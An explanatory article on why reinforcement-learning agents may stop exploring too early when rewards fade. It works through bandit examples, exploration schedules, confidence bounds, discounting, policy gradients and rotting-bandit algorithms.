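# Exploration and exploitation when rewards fade: why a learning agent may stop too early

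## What exploration and exploitation are, and how rewards can fade

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in some environment (a game, a warehouse, a music service) and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it did. Nobody shows it the correct action, so it has to learn which actions lead to high rewards by trying them. At every step, it can either take the action that has worked best so far, which is exploitation, or take one it knows less about, which is exploration.

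The choice between exploring and exploiting gets harder when rewards shrink. A listener enjoys a song less by its tenth play, and a bonus that a designer added to make an agent curious shrinks as the agent explores. A shrinking reward leads the agent to stop what it has been doing. Designers often want this, but it can also make the agent stop exploring before it finds something better.

### The learning loop

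At each step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and is often a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game. The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The agent cannot see the return in advance, so it keeps value estimates: guesses at how much reward will follow from a situation, or from an action in that situation. An agent that only exploits takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it corrects its guess. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the standard correction for the value V of a situation s:

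V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, η is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed error is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected. For example, if the estimate was 4, the reward is 6, no further reward follows and η is 0.5, the new estimate is 5. Estimates therefore lag behind the rewards, which does little harm unless the rewards change.

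If the agent's situation never changes, the problem becomes a bandit problem, named after the slang for a slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, and its choices have no other consequences. Much of the theory of exploration concerns this simple case. In *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth explain that the full problem is harder because rewards may arrive late, so an agent's early estimates may not be a random sample of what an action is worth.

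Extrinsic rewards, such as points in a game, come from the task itself. The agent's training system generates intrinsic rewards, for instance when the agent reaches an unfamiliar place. Designers add intrinsic rewards when extrinsic rewards are so rare that an agent could wander for a long time without receiving any.

### What a trial costs and what it buys

Suppose an agent will make twenty visits to a garden with two fruit bushes, and can pick from one bush per visit. It knows that the near bush gives 4 berries every time. It has never tried the far bush, which is equally likely to give 1 berry every time or 6 berries every time. The agent can find out which by picking from it once.

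The far bush yields 3.5 berries on average, less than 4, so an agent that only exploits never goes there and finishes with 80. An agent that starts with the far bush can expect 3.5 berries on that visit, then spends the other nineteen visits at whichever bush proved better. Half the time that bush gives 6 berries a visit and half the time 4, so the expected total is 3.5 + 19 × 5 = 98.5. On average, the trial loses half a berry on the first visit and gains nineteen over the rest. On the twentieth visit, the same trial would still lose half a berry on average but gain nothing, because no visits would remain in which to use what the agent learned.

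Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with the best way of acting had the payoffs been known. For a bandit with fixed payoffs it is a sum over all T choices:

R(T) = Σ (m − mₜ), for t = 1 to T

where m is the mean payoff of the best arm and mₜ the mean payoff of the arm the agent chose at step t. If the far bush gives 6 berries, an agent that never leaves the near bush loses 2 per visit, or 40 over twenty visits. If the far bush gives 1, the agent that tried it loses 3 berries, once. Theorists usually ask that average regret, R(T)/T, shrink towards zero as T grows, a property that *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) calls "no-regret". Staying at the near bush fails this test whenever the far bush is better, since the loss stays at 2 berries per visit however long the agent carries on.

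*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a practical reason to count losses along the way instead of judging a learner only by the option it ends up choosing. People use a bandit algorithm's answers from the first round, without waiting for it to converge. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that bounds on regret are easier to interpret than bounds on plain return, because regret per step falls as the agent learns.

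Some methods for bandits have proven limits on regret, including confidence bounds, which add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate. Agents built on neural networks mostly don't use such methods. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), modern algorithms for these agents rely on various heuristics, including intrinsic rewards for novelty or prediction error, and exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together remains an open problem. So for most large agents, how long exploration lasts depends on settings chosen by a designer, several of which decrease during training.

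### Five things that people call fading reward

*Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* lists among the key assumptions of standard bandit theory that the agent's choices do not affect the arms' rewards. In *Rotting Bandits*, Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) dropped this assumption and let an arm's expected reward decline with the number of times the agent has pulled it. This is called rested decay because an arm keeps its value when the agent isn't pulling it. For example, a listener may tire of a genre after hearing it repeatedly.

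In restless decay, an option's payoff falls with time, as news goes out of date whether or not anyone reads it. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, write the mean payoff of arm i as μᵢ(t, n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the agent has already pulled that arm. The mean payoff depends only on n under rested decay and only on t under restless decay. In their setting, it never rises as either increases.

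If an agent knew every arm's current payoff, its best plan under either kind of decay alone would be to always choose the arm with the highest one. This plan can fail when a garden contains both kinds. Suppose the near bush holds enough fruit for ten visits at 5 berries each, and the fruit stays until it is picked. The far bush gives 4 berries a visit but drops all its fruit after the tenth round. Over twenty rounds, always choosing the richer bush yields 50 berries in the first ten and then nothing. Spending the first ten rounds at the far bush and the last ten at the near one yields 40 plus 50, or 90. But if the near bush never ran out, staying there for all twenty rounds would yield 100, and starting at the far bush would be a mistake. A learner cannot tell in advance which garden it is in. Seznec and colleagues proved that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, every learning strategy has regret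 of at least about T/8 on some problem that mixes the two kinds of decay, so its average regret per round does not shrink as T grows.

Regret also depends on what the agent is compared with. In the example, the agent that always took the richer bush has a regret of zero against the best single bush, which yields 50, but a regret of 40 against the best sequence of visits. Seznec and colleagues use the second, stricter comparison. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, likewise defines regret against the best policy within a specified class. If that class contains only fixed choices, regret can leave out most of the loss when payoffs fade.

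A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward that is high for unfamiliar situations and falls as they become familiar. In the simplest version, the training system counts the visits to each situation, N, and gives a bonus of 1/N or 1/√N. Under the second formula, the bonus is 1 at the first visit, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth. The bonus is added to the task's own reward, which stays the same.

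A designer can reduce the reward for each repeat of an event to discourage farming, which is repeating a rewarded event for its own sake. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If the first touch earns 1 point and each later touch earns half as much as the last, the total never exceeds 2 points. A satiation reward, which an agent receives for relieving an internal need such as hunger, also drops with repetition but recovers as the need returns.

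An agent's exploration rate can fall on a schedule. Many agents take a random action with a small probability, ε, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. With two options and ε fixed at 0.1, the agent picks the worse-looking one on 5% of steps forever, so designers commonly lower ε during training. The rewards don't change, but the agent explores less, and a steep schedule can leave an option untried. If ε starts at 0.1 and halves at every visit, the chance that a random choice ever takes the agent to the far bush is below 10%.

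The table runs the garden through all five. The agent has often picked from the near bush and has barely tried the far one.

| What fades | What changes in the garden | What the agent should do | Mistake it may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff, with use | The near bush gives 4 berries, then 3.6, then 3.24; the far bush keeps its fruit | Switch once the next picking would be poorer than one from the far bush | It averages its past pickings, expects 3.6 berries where the next visit gives 2.9, and stays too long |
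| Payoff, with time | Both bushes drop fruit as the season passes, picked or not | Choose the bush that pays more today, and check old figures again | It relies on a count from weeks ago and walks to a bare bush |
| Novelty bonus | The berries stay the same; the extra points for visiting the far bush shrink | Use the early visits to learn what the far bush bears, then choose by berries | It gives up on the far bush when the points run out, before it has found the fruit at the back |
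| Designer's payment for repeats | The berries stay the same; the points for touching a bush halve each time | Stop touching bushes for points and fill the basket | It stops picking altogether, although filling the basket takes many visits to the same bush |
| Exploration rate | Neither berries nor points change; random visits become rarer | Settle on the better bush after trying both enough | It settles on the near bush with the far one untried |

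In the first four rows, the same bush can give different rewards on two visits that look identical to the agent. The reward is therefore non-stationary, and the agent's value estimates start to become outdated as soon as it forms them.

An observer can usually tell these cases apart by recording task reward, bonuses and the exploration rate separately, along with how often the agent has taken each action. If task reward drops only for heavily used actions, that suggests rewards are fading with use. A drop across all actions, including neglected ones, suggests they are fading with time. If task reward per action holds steady while total reward falls, the likely cause is a shrinking bonus or a reduction made by the designer. If all rewards hold steady while the agent's choices narrow, the likely cause is the exploration schedule or the agent simply growing surer of its estimates.

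### Why discounting is a different matter

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards further in the future. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which gives the agent an incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

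Discounting and wear are easy to confuse because they can produce the same series of numbers. Suppose a bush gives 4 berries at every visit, indefinitely, and an agent discounts future rewards with γ = 0.9. The discounted return is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, which sums to 40. If the agent doesn't discount but the bush's yield falls by a tenth at each picking, the return is the same sum. The difference appears in what the bush is worth after ten visits. In the first case it is still worth 40, because the agent always discounts from the present moment, so discounting alone doesn't make the bush less valuable with repeated visits. In the second case it is worth 40 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 14, because the yield itself has fallen.

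The discount factor γ affects how willing the agent is to explore. In the original garden, with no limit on visits, trying the far bush means giving up half a berry now to gain one berry on average at every later visit. Those later berries are worth γ/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds one half only if γ is above 1/3. An agent with a lower γ will never try the far bush, for reasons unrelated to repetition.

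### When losing interest is the right response

An agent may be right to stop visiting a bush. The bush may be bare, or the agent may have picked from both bushes often enough to know what each one bears, so that more trials would lose it berries and teach it nothing. Stopping is a failure when a better option remains undiscovered. You can't tell from the agent's rewards alone which of these has happened.

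An agent that visits the near bush twenty times and gets 4 berries each time has the same record whether the far bush bears 1 berry or 6. It has lost nothing by staying if the far bush bears 1, but it has lost 40 berries if the far bush bears 6. According to Poole and Mackworth, an agent that always exploits keeps repeating one action and does not explore enough to find a better one that looks worse on current estimates. The agent can correct its estimate for the far bush only by going there.

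Different kinds of fading have opposite effects on exploration. A near bush that wears out drives the agent towards the far one, where it may discover something it would otherwise have missed. When a novelty bonus runs out or an exploration rate reaches zero, the agent loses a reason to explore, and if it has not yet learned what the far bush bears, it probably never will.

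## Deciding how quickly to stop exploring

With the two bushes, a single trial was enough to show which was better, because each bush gave the same number of berries every time. When payoffs vary by chance, a trial can make the better option look worse, and an agent can settle on the worse option permanently even though neither option's average payoff ever changes.

### How a bad start becomes permanent

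Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. B is better by 0.1 per round on average. An agent knows A's reward and starts with B. From then on it follows the greedy rule, exploiting at every step by choosing the option with the higher average reward so far, or B if they tie.

B's average is below 0.5 exactly when B has failed more often than it has paid. So keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when B pays and drops by 1 when it fails. The agent leaves B when the score first reaches −1. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. The first pick takes the score straight to −1 with probability 0.4. With probability 0.6 it takes the score to 1, and the score must then fall by one step twice, each time with probability q. Therefore

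q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The score climbs by 0.2 per pick on average, so it can't be certain to keep falling below every level it reaches, and this rules out 1. The agent abandons B with probability 2/3.

Once the agent leaves B, it never returns, because A's average stays at 0.5 and B's average can't change unless the agent picks B. Agents that leave make five picks on average before leaving, and three in five of them leave after the first. Each then loses 0.1 per round, so the expected regret is about 66 after 1,000 rounds and about 66,700 after a million. Picking B again corrects an overestimate of it, but an agent that underrates B stops picking it and so never discovers the error.

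A designer can start the agent with an inflated estimate of B. If the agent begins as though B had already paid ten times, the score has to fall eleven steps, and the probability of abandoning B drops to (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%. This is much better, but in the runs where the agent does abandon B, the loss still grows in proportion to time. The inflated estimate also wastes picks when B is bad. If B paid only 40% of the time, the agent would need about 55 picks to abandon it.

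Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when the greedy rule gets stuck. They considered agents that know in advance which patterns of payoffs are possible, and showed that the rule fails if one of those patterns is a "decoy", in which the worse option has its true average payoff but is the best choice. In the example, A pays 0.5 on average whether B pays 0.6 or 0.4, so an agent that wrongly believes B pays 0.4 can't discover its mistake by picking A. If the agent knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, it could work out B's average from A's, and there would be no decoy. When a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample of each option, it has some chance of choosing the worse option in every later round. The proven lower bound on that chance may be very small, so the theorem shows that permanent lock-in is possible in most bandit problems,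 not that it is frequent.

Greedy agents sometimes succeed. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, point to the best backgammon program of its day and to systems for controlling elevators, all of which learned without deliberate exploration. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) gives bounds on a greedy agent's regret that grow more slowly than time when there are many options. If hundreds of options include dozens of good ones, an agent loses little reward by wrongly dropping one of them.

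A greedy agent can also benefit from another agent's exploration. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), its regret can stay below a constant if it shares data with an algorithm that samples the best option often enough. A designer who compares the two algorithms on pooled data may therefore conclude that exploration is unnecessary and switch off the algorithm that was doing it.

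### Exploring on a schedule

Random exploration can rescue an agent that has dropped B, provided the exploration rate doesn't fall too fast. Suppose that from round 2 on, the agent explores in round t with probability 1/t². The chance that it never explores again is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = (1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × … = 1/2

Almost everything cancels, leaving (T + 1)/(2T) after T rounds, which tends to one half. If the probability is 1/t instead, the chance of no exploration up to round T is

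1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

which tends to zero.

The two schedules differ in how many exploratory rounds they produce in total. Under 1/t², the expected number is 0.64 over all time. Under 1/t, it is about 6.5 by round 1,000 and 13.4 by round one million, and it keeps growing. An agent that is still wrong at round 100 has a 99% chance of never exploring again under 1/t². Under 1/t, it has a 10% chance of not exploring again by round 1,000 and a 1% chance of not exploring again by round 10,000.

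An agent that left B after a single failure may need to try it more than once to correct the mistake. The next try must give a reward to bring B's average back to 0.5, and even then the agent has a 2/3 chance of leaving again. A single exploratory pick of B therefore ends the mistake for good with probability 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%, so the agent has to keep returning to B to be sure of ending it.

Singh and colleagues turned this into a general condition. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every situation that it visits infinitely often, and it must act greedily in the limit. The first part holds if, in each such situation, the probabilities of choosing any given action add up to infinity over all visits. Taking a random action with probability ε = c/n(s) meets both requirements, where n(s) counts the visits to situation s and c is between 0 and 1. They proved that such exploration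 leads a standard learning rule to the best policy, provided the learning rates also decline suitably. The proof applies to agents that store a separate value for each action in each situation and can get from any situation to any other, so it does not cover neural networks.

The count must include only visits to that situation, not all rounds. Suppose an agent enters a certain room only at rounds 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, and the designer has set ε = 1/t, where t is theall-rounds count. Inside the room, the exploration probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, which is the 1/t² schedule again. The agent has a one-half chance of never exploring there, even though the schedule looks safe. Many designers lower ε based on the total number of rounds, so the agent explores least in the places it reaches late or rarely.

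Slower schedules have drawbacks too. With ε fixed at 0.1, even an agent that has ranked A and B correctly loses about 5,000 in reward over a million rounds. Singh and colleagues note that agents whose exploration fades adapt more and more slowly, which matters if payoffs fall with use. They also found that if the learning rate shrinks to zero, as their proofs require, an agent that explores for ever can no longer learn from what it finds.

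### Exploring where the evidence is thin

A schedule takes no account of how much the agent knows about each option. It sends the agent to B just as often after one trial as after a thousand. An upper confidence bound does, because the margin it adds to each option's average depends on how often the agent has tried that option. *Exploration and Exploitation* describes a common version, UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent picks the option a with the highest value of

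x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

where x̄ₐ is the average payoff of a so far, nₐ is the number of times the agent has picked it, and t is the total number of picks.

Suppose the agent tries each option once and gets 0.5 from A and 0 from B, the result that would make a greedy agent abandon B. The scores are now 1.68 for A and 1.18 for B, so the agent picks A. After three picks the scores are 1.55 and 1.48, and it picks A again. After four picks they are 1.46 and 1.67, so it returns to B. While the agent keeps picking A, ln t grows but n for B stays the same, so B's margin rises without limit while A's shrinks. B's score must therefore eventually overtake A's, however badly B started.

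This revival adds little regret because ln t grows slowly. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins had already shown in 1985 that, under certain technical assumptions, no method that does well on every problem can beat logarithmic growth. Roughly, this is because the chance that a good option still looks bad falls exponentially with the number of times the agent samples it. Over T rounds, the agent needs to push that chance below about 1/T, which takes a number of samples proportional to ln T.

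In the example, balancing the two scores gives about 250 picks of A in the first 1,000 rounds and about 2,500 in the first million. The corresponding losses are 25 and 250, compared with 66 and 66,700 for the greedy agent.

A loss that grows only logarithmically can still be large over a run of ordinary length. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, computed exactly how various rules perform over up to 2,400 choices between two options that each pay 0 or 1. The greedy rules did badly in all four of his test cases because they often stuck to the worse option. But the usual versions of UCB lost five to ten times as many successes as the optimal plan. When he cut the coefficient that scales the margin from 2 to 0.18, below the range that the theory requires, the loss fell to about twice that of the optimal plan. A designer with a few thousand trials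 should therefore tune the margin, starting from the textbook value.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead of a margin. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average reward. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose the agent knows that A's average reward is 0.5 and at first considers every success rate for B equally likely. After one failure, it has a 25% chance of drawing a value above 0.5 for B, and after three failures, about 6%. That chance changes only when the agent tries B again, no matter how many rounds it spends on A.

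The guarantee behind UCB1's margin assumes independent samples, which are rare in reinforcement learning beyond bandits, as *Exploration and Exploitation* points out.

### When an optimal agent stops before it knows

The argument for returning to B forever assumes no discounting. An agent with a low enough γ had no reason to try the far bush even once. Similarly, an agent that discounts future rewards may do best to give up on B even while B could still be the better option. Economists call this incomplete learning.

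Suppose the agent knows that B gives a reward with probability either 0.6 or 0.2, and at first thinks these equally likely. Its discount factor γ is 0.9. Let w be the agent's current probability that the true value is 0.6. Trying B once instead of A lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.5 − (0.2 + 0.4w), or 0.3 − 0.4w. At best, that one trial would reveal which value is correct. The agent would then gain 0.1 in every later round if the value is 0.6, for an expected discounted gain of 0.1w × γ/(1 − γ), or 0.9w. This gain is smaller than the immediate loss when w is below about 0.23, so trying B isn't worthwhile even if one trial would give perfect information.

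Each failure halves the odds that B is good, so two failures in a row lower w from 0.5 to 0.2, and the agent should then choose A for ever. If B is good, it fails twice in a row 16% of the time, so even the agent's best plan has at least a 16% chance of settling on the worse option. A more patient agent, with γ at 0.99, should give up on B only after six failures in a row. A good B produces such a run 0.4% of the time, so the mistake is rarer but still possible.

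The general tool for such problems is the Gittins index. An option's index is the sure payoff that would make the agent indifferent between that payoff and the option. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, sets out the conditions under which always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. If one option has a sure payoff, as A does, the rule in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) is to try the uncertain option while its index exceeds that payoff and to avoid it once its index is lower. The agent learns nothing about B while avoiding it, so B's index doesn't change and the agent never tries B again.

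Michael Rothschild found in 1974 that a seller who chooses from a short list of prices without knowing how customers will respond is not certain to learn which price is best, even when following the optimal discounted policy. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that extends the result to many options and other kinds of payoff. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, restate it for bandits with independent options, writing that with any discounting there is some probability that the decision maker "optimally settles for an objectively suboptimal arm". Jacko adds that the result depends on discounting, since Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that a decision maker who follows the undiscounted version of the index rule does learn which option is best.

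An agent can also stop learning while it continues to act. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the customer's decision gives no evidence about which curve is correct. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two thirds and tries to earn the most from the next customer will charge 1, so that belief never changes. Harrison and colleagues showed that prices can also drift towards this point from other starting beliefs. They tested two modified policies that avoid getting stuck there, and proved that the expected loss of each stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

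Designers often choose the discount factor γ to keep training stable, but they may also want the agent to find the best option in the long run. An agent that correctly maximises its discounted return may stop exploring before it finds that option, so missing it doesn't necessarily mean the agent learned badly. When the agent is already maximising that return, a better learning algorithm won't help.

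### Agents that adjust their action probabilities directly

Many agents built on neural networks have no separate exploration rule. They learn a policy that gives each action a probability, and they explore only because the less likely actions keep some probability. As the policy concentrates probability on fewer actions, exploration decreases automatically.

With two actions, such a policy can use one adjustable number, θ, and pick B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is a softmax policy. The policy gradient method moves θ in the direction that raises the expected payoff. If B pays Δ more than A on average, the slope is

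p(1 − p)Δ

because the expected payoff rises by Δ per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of θ. At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25Δ, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.0099Δ, about 25 times weaker. So an agent that has wrongly turned away from B gets only a faint push back, even if it can compute the slope exactly. With Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 1,080 updates. Starting from p = 0.001, it takes about 10,100.

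A real agent has to estimate the slope from the actions it takes. In the simplest method, the gradient bandit algorithm, each action has its own preference score. When the agent picks an action, it raises that action's score by the product of the learning rate, the reward, and one minus the action's probability, and lowers the other scores by the same total. Because A gives a reward of 0.5 each time and the agent has nothing to compare that with, an unlucky run of A's makes further A's more likely, an effect called premature commitment.

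As with the schedules, whether the agent can stop trying B for ever depends on whether B's probabilities over successive picks add up to a finite number. During a long run of A's, the factor of one minus A's probability makes each step smaller than the last. With a learning rate of 1, B's probability falls roughly as 1/t, which adds up to infinity, so the agent is certain to try B again. Without that factor, A's score rises by 0.5 every time, and B's odds shrink by about 39% at each pick. B's probabilities then add up to a finite number, and an agent starting from even odds has about a 13% chance of never trying B.

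Mei and colleagues proved that the plain gradient bandit algorithm eventually converges to the best action, even if it favors a worse one first. Earlier proofs needed learning rates that were very small or declined over time. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) showed that a constant rate is enough, and *Small steps no more* (2025) showed that any constant rate works, however large. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended the result to policies that compute their scores from features, under certain assumptions about those features.

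These guarantees describe the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. If the learning rate in the example is raised to 10, B's probability during a run of A's falls to about 0.1/t. An agent that has picked only A for its first 100 rounds then has about a 40% chance of not trying B by round one million. The theorem applies to this agent, but it is little use to a designer who stops training at round 100,000. The proofs also concern bandits, so they don't cover a large network that learns a long task.

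Entropy regularisation is the usual countermeasure. Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability, and for two actions it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The designer adds τ times the entropy to the quantity that the agent maximises, where τ is a small positive number. The slope becomes

p(1 − p)[Δ + τ ln((1 − p)/p)]

The extra term pushes towards B when B is rare and towards A when A is rare. With Δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the push towards B at p = 0.01 is 5.6 times as strong as without the term. But the agent now settles at p = 0.73, where the bracket is zero, so it keeps picking the worse option 27% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.02 makes it settle at p = 0.993, but the push at p = 0.01 is then only 1.9 times as strong as without the term.

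*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* concludes that regularisation isn't needed for eventual convergence in this simple setting. Regularisation can still change how long the agent stays stuck. Designers often start with a larger τ and reduce it during training, which brings back the problem of choosing a schedule. The entropy term carries the same factor p(1 − p) as the payoff term, so it also becomes weak once the agent has almost stopped choosing B. Because it is better at keeping the probability of B from collapsing than at restoring it, τ should stay high until the agent has tried both actions often enough to compare them. When people train language models this way, entropy can fall fast enough to need separate remedies.

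## Choosing among actions whose payoff falls with use

An agent that keeps using a fading option sees its rewards decline, so it will eventually correct its mistake, unlike an agent that abandons a good option after one failure. But the correction may take a long time. The agent averages past payoffs to smooth out random variation, and because those payoffs date from when the option was fresher, the average makes the option look better than it is.

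Levine and colleagues introduced the rotting bandit, a bandit problem with rested decay. The agent has K options and knows only that each one's mean payoff is positive and never rises with use. The researchers had in mind advertisements that lose their effect on a viewer and crowdsourcing workers who get bored. They measured regret against the best sequence of choices.

### What an informed agent would do

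In *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) showed that an agent that knows how each option's mean payoff falls with use does best by always picking the option with the highest current mean. An unused option keeps its value, so the total reward depends only on how many times the agent picks each option, not on the order. Over T rounds, the agent can't collect more than the T largest payoffs available. Each option offers its payoffs in descending order, so always taking the highest one collects exactly those.

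The argument fails if payoffs rise with use, as they do when workers improve with practice. An option's best payoffs may then come only after many poor ones. Heidari and colleagues found this case much harder, even without noise in the payoffs.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options, A and B, in each of ten rounds. A pays 1 the first time, and its payoff halves with each later pick. The agent knows that B always pays 0.3. It starts with A.

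| Picks of A so far | Latest payoff | Average payoff | What A would pay next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.47 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.008 |

An informed agent picks A twice and B eight times, and earns 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9. An agent that judges each action by its latest payoff switches only after A pays 0.25, so it picks A three times and earns 3.85. An agent that judges each action by its full average stays with A for seven rounds, until A pays less than 0.02, and earns about 2.88.

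Without noise, trusting the latest payoff is close to the best any learner can do. If payoffs start no higher than L and drop by at most L per pick, this rule has regret of at most L(K − 1), however long the run. No learner can guarantee regret below half that limit. In the example, the limit is 1 and the agent's regret is 0.05.

The longer an option has paid well, the longer its full average takes to reflect a drop. In one of their tests, Levine and colleagues gave the agent 30,000 rounds, one option that always paid 0.5 on average, and another that paid 1 for its first 7,500 picks and 0.4 from then on. The second option's full average would take 45,000 picks to fall to 0.5, so an agent that always picks the option with the higher full average would still be using it when the run ended. By then, the agent would have lost 0.1 in each of 22,500 rounds compared with the first option, or 2,250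 in total.

### Averaging only recent payoffs

When payoffs are noisy, the latest one alone is a poor guide, because a single unlucky result can make a good option look worn out. The agent can instead average the last h payoffs from each option. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the mean payoff falls by d at each pick, this average has a typical random error of σ/√h and overstates the next payoff by d(h + 1)/2. A larger h reduces the first error but increases the second.

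Suppose an action's payoff falls by d = 0.01 with each use and varies randomly with standard deviation σ = 0.4. An agent that uses the latest payoff to estimate the next has a random error of 0.4 but overestimates by only 0.01 on average. Averaging the last 100 payoffs cuts the random error to 0.04 but raises the overestimate to about 0.5. The combined error is smallest when the agent averages about the last 15 payoffs, which gives a random error of 0.10 and an overestimate of 0.08. If the payoff fell a hundred times more slowly, the best number to average would be about 320. A designer who doesn't know how fast payoffs fall therefore can't choose the best number in advance.

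The sliding-window average, the method in *Rotting Bandits*, uses one window length, M, for the whole run. The agent first picks every option M times in rotation. After that, it always picks the option with the highest average over its last M payoffs. The window length is

M = α (4σT/K)^(2/3) (ln(√2 T))^(1/3)

rounded up, where α is a constant that the designer sets. In the test with 30,000 rounds, the noise had a variance of 0.2, and the α that minimises the proven regret bound gives a window of about 1,240. Leaving noise aside, the agent would need about 1,040 poor picks of the second option before its window average fell below 0.5, for a loss of about 104. The opening rotation costs nothing here, because the second option's good payoffs are still there afterwards.

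If the agent doesn't know how long the run will last, it can restart the method with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In simulations, this version beat UCB1 and two UCB1 variants that discount or drop old payoffs in all 100 runs. Its proven regret bound grows roughly as K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

A designer who knows the shape of the decline can do better. Suppose every option's payoff follows one of a few known curves that fall towards zero, but the agent doesn't know which. For each option, Levine and colleagues' agent compares the total reward so far with the total that each curve predicts, and adopts the closest curve. It then picks the option with the highest predicted payoff. Under their assumptions, the regret bound shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, because the agent identifies the curves early and has time to make up for its first mistakes. This guarantee doesn't apply if the true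 curve isn't among those the designer supplied.

### Windows that adjust to the data

Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, avoided choosing a single window. Their method, FEWA (filtering on expanding window average), starts each round by comparing the latest payoff from every option. It drops any option that falls short of the best by more than chance could plausibly explain. It then repeats this with the remaining options, using averages over the last two payoffs, then the last three, and so on. The allowance for chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, where h is the number of payoffs averaged, so short windows remove options that have recently become much worse, and long windows detect smaller differences. When the window covers a remaining option's whole history, the agent picks that option.

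In a follow-up from 2020, Seznec and colleagues simplified this into a single score for each option, in a method called RAW-UCB (rotting adaptive window upper confidence bound). For every window length h, the agent takes the average of the last h payoffs and adds a margin for chance. The option's score is the smallest of these sums:

minimum over h of [ average of last h payoffs + σ√(2α ln t / h) ]

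Here t is the round and α is a constant, different from the α in the formula for M. The agent picks the option with the highest score. Taking the minimum makes sense because payoffs only fall. Apart from noise, an option's past average is at least as high as its next mean payoff, so each sum is an upper limit on that payoff, and the smallest is the most precise.

For example, suppose an option's payoff was about 1 on each of its first 100 picks and about 0.2 on each of the last 20, with σ = 0.1, α = 4 and t = 200. The latest payoff alone gives a sum of 0.85, because the margin on a single observation is large. The last 20 payoffs give 0.35, and the full history gives 0.93. The score is the smallest of these sums, 0.35, so the agent will prefer an option with a steady payoff of 0.5. An agent that used the full history would not have switched yet.

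FEWA's regret over T rounds is at most

13σ(√(KT) + K)√(ln T) + 2KL

where L again limits the starting payoffs and the drop at each pick. RAW-UCB has a bound of the same form with different constants. For payoffs that never change, no method can guarantee regret below about σ√(KT)/10. Both expressions grow as √T, apart from the logarithm, and this is the sense in which decay makes the problem no harder. Over a million rounds √T is 1,000, while the T^(2/3) in the bound for the fixed window is 10,000.

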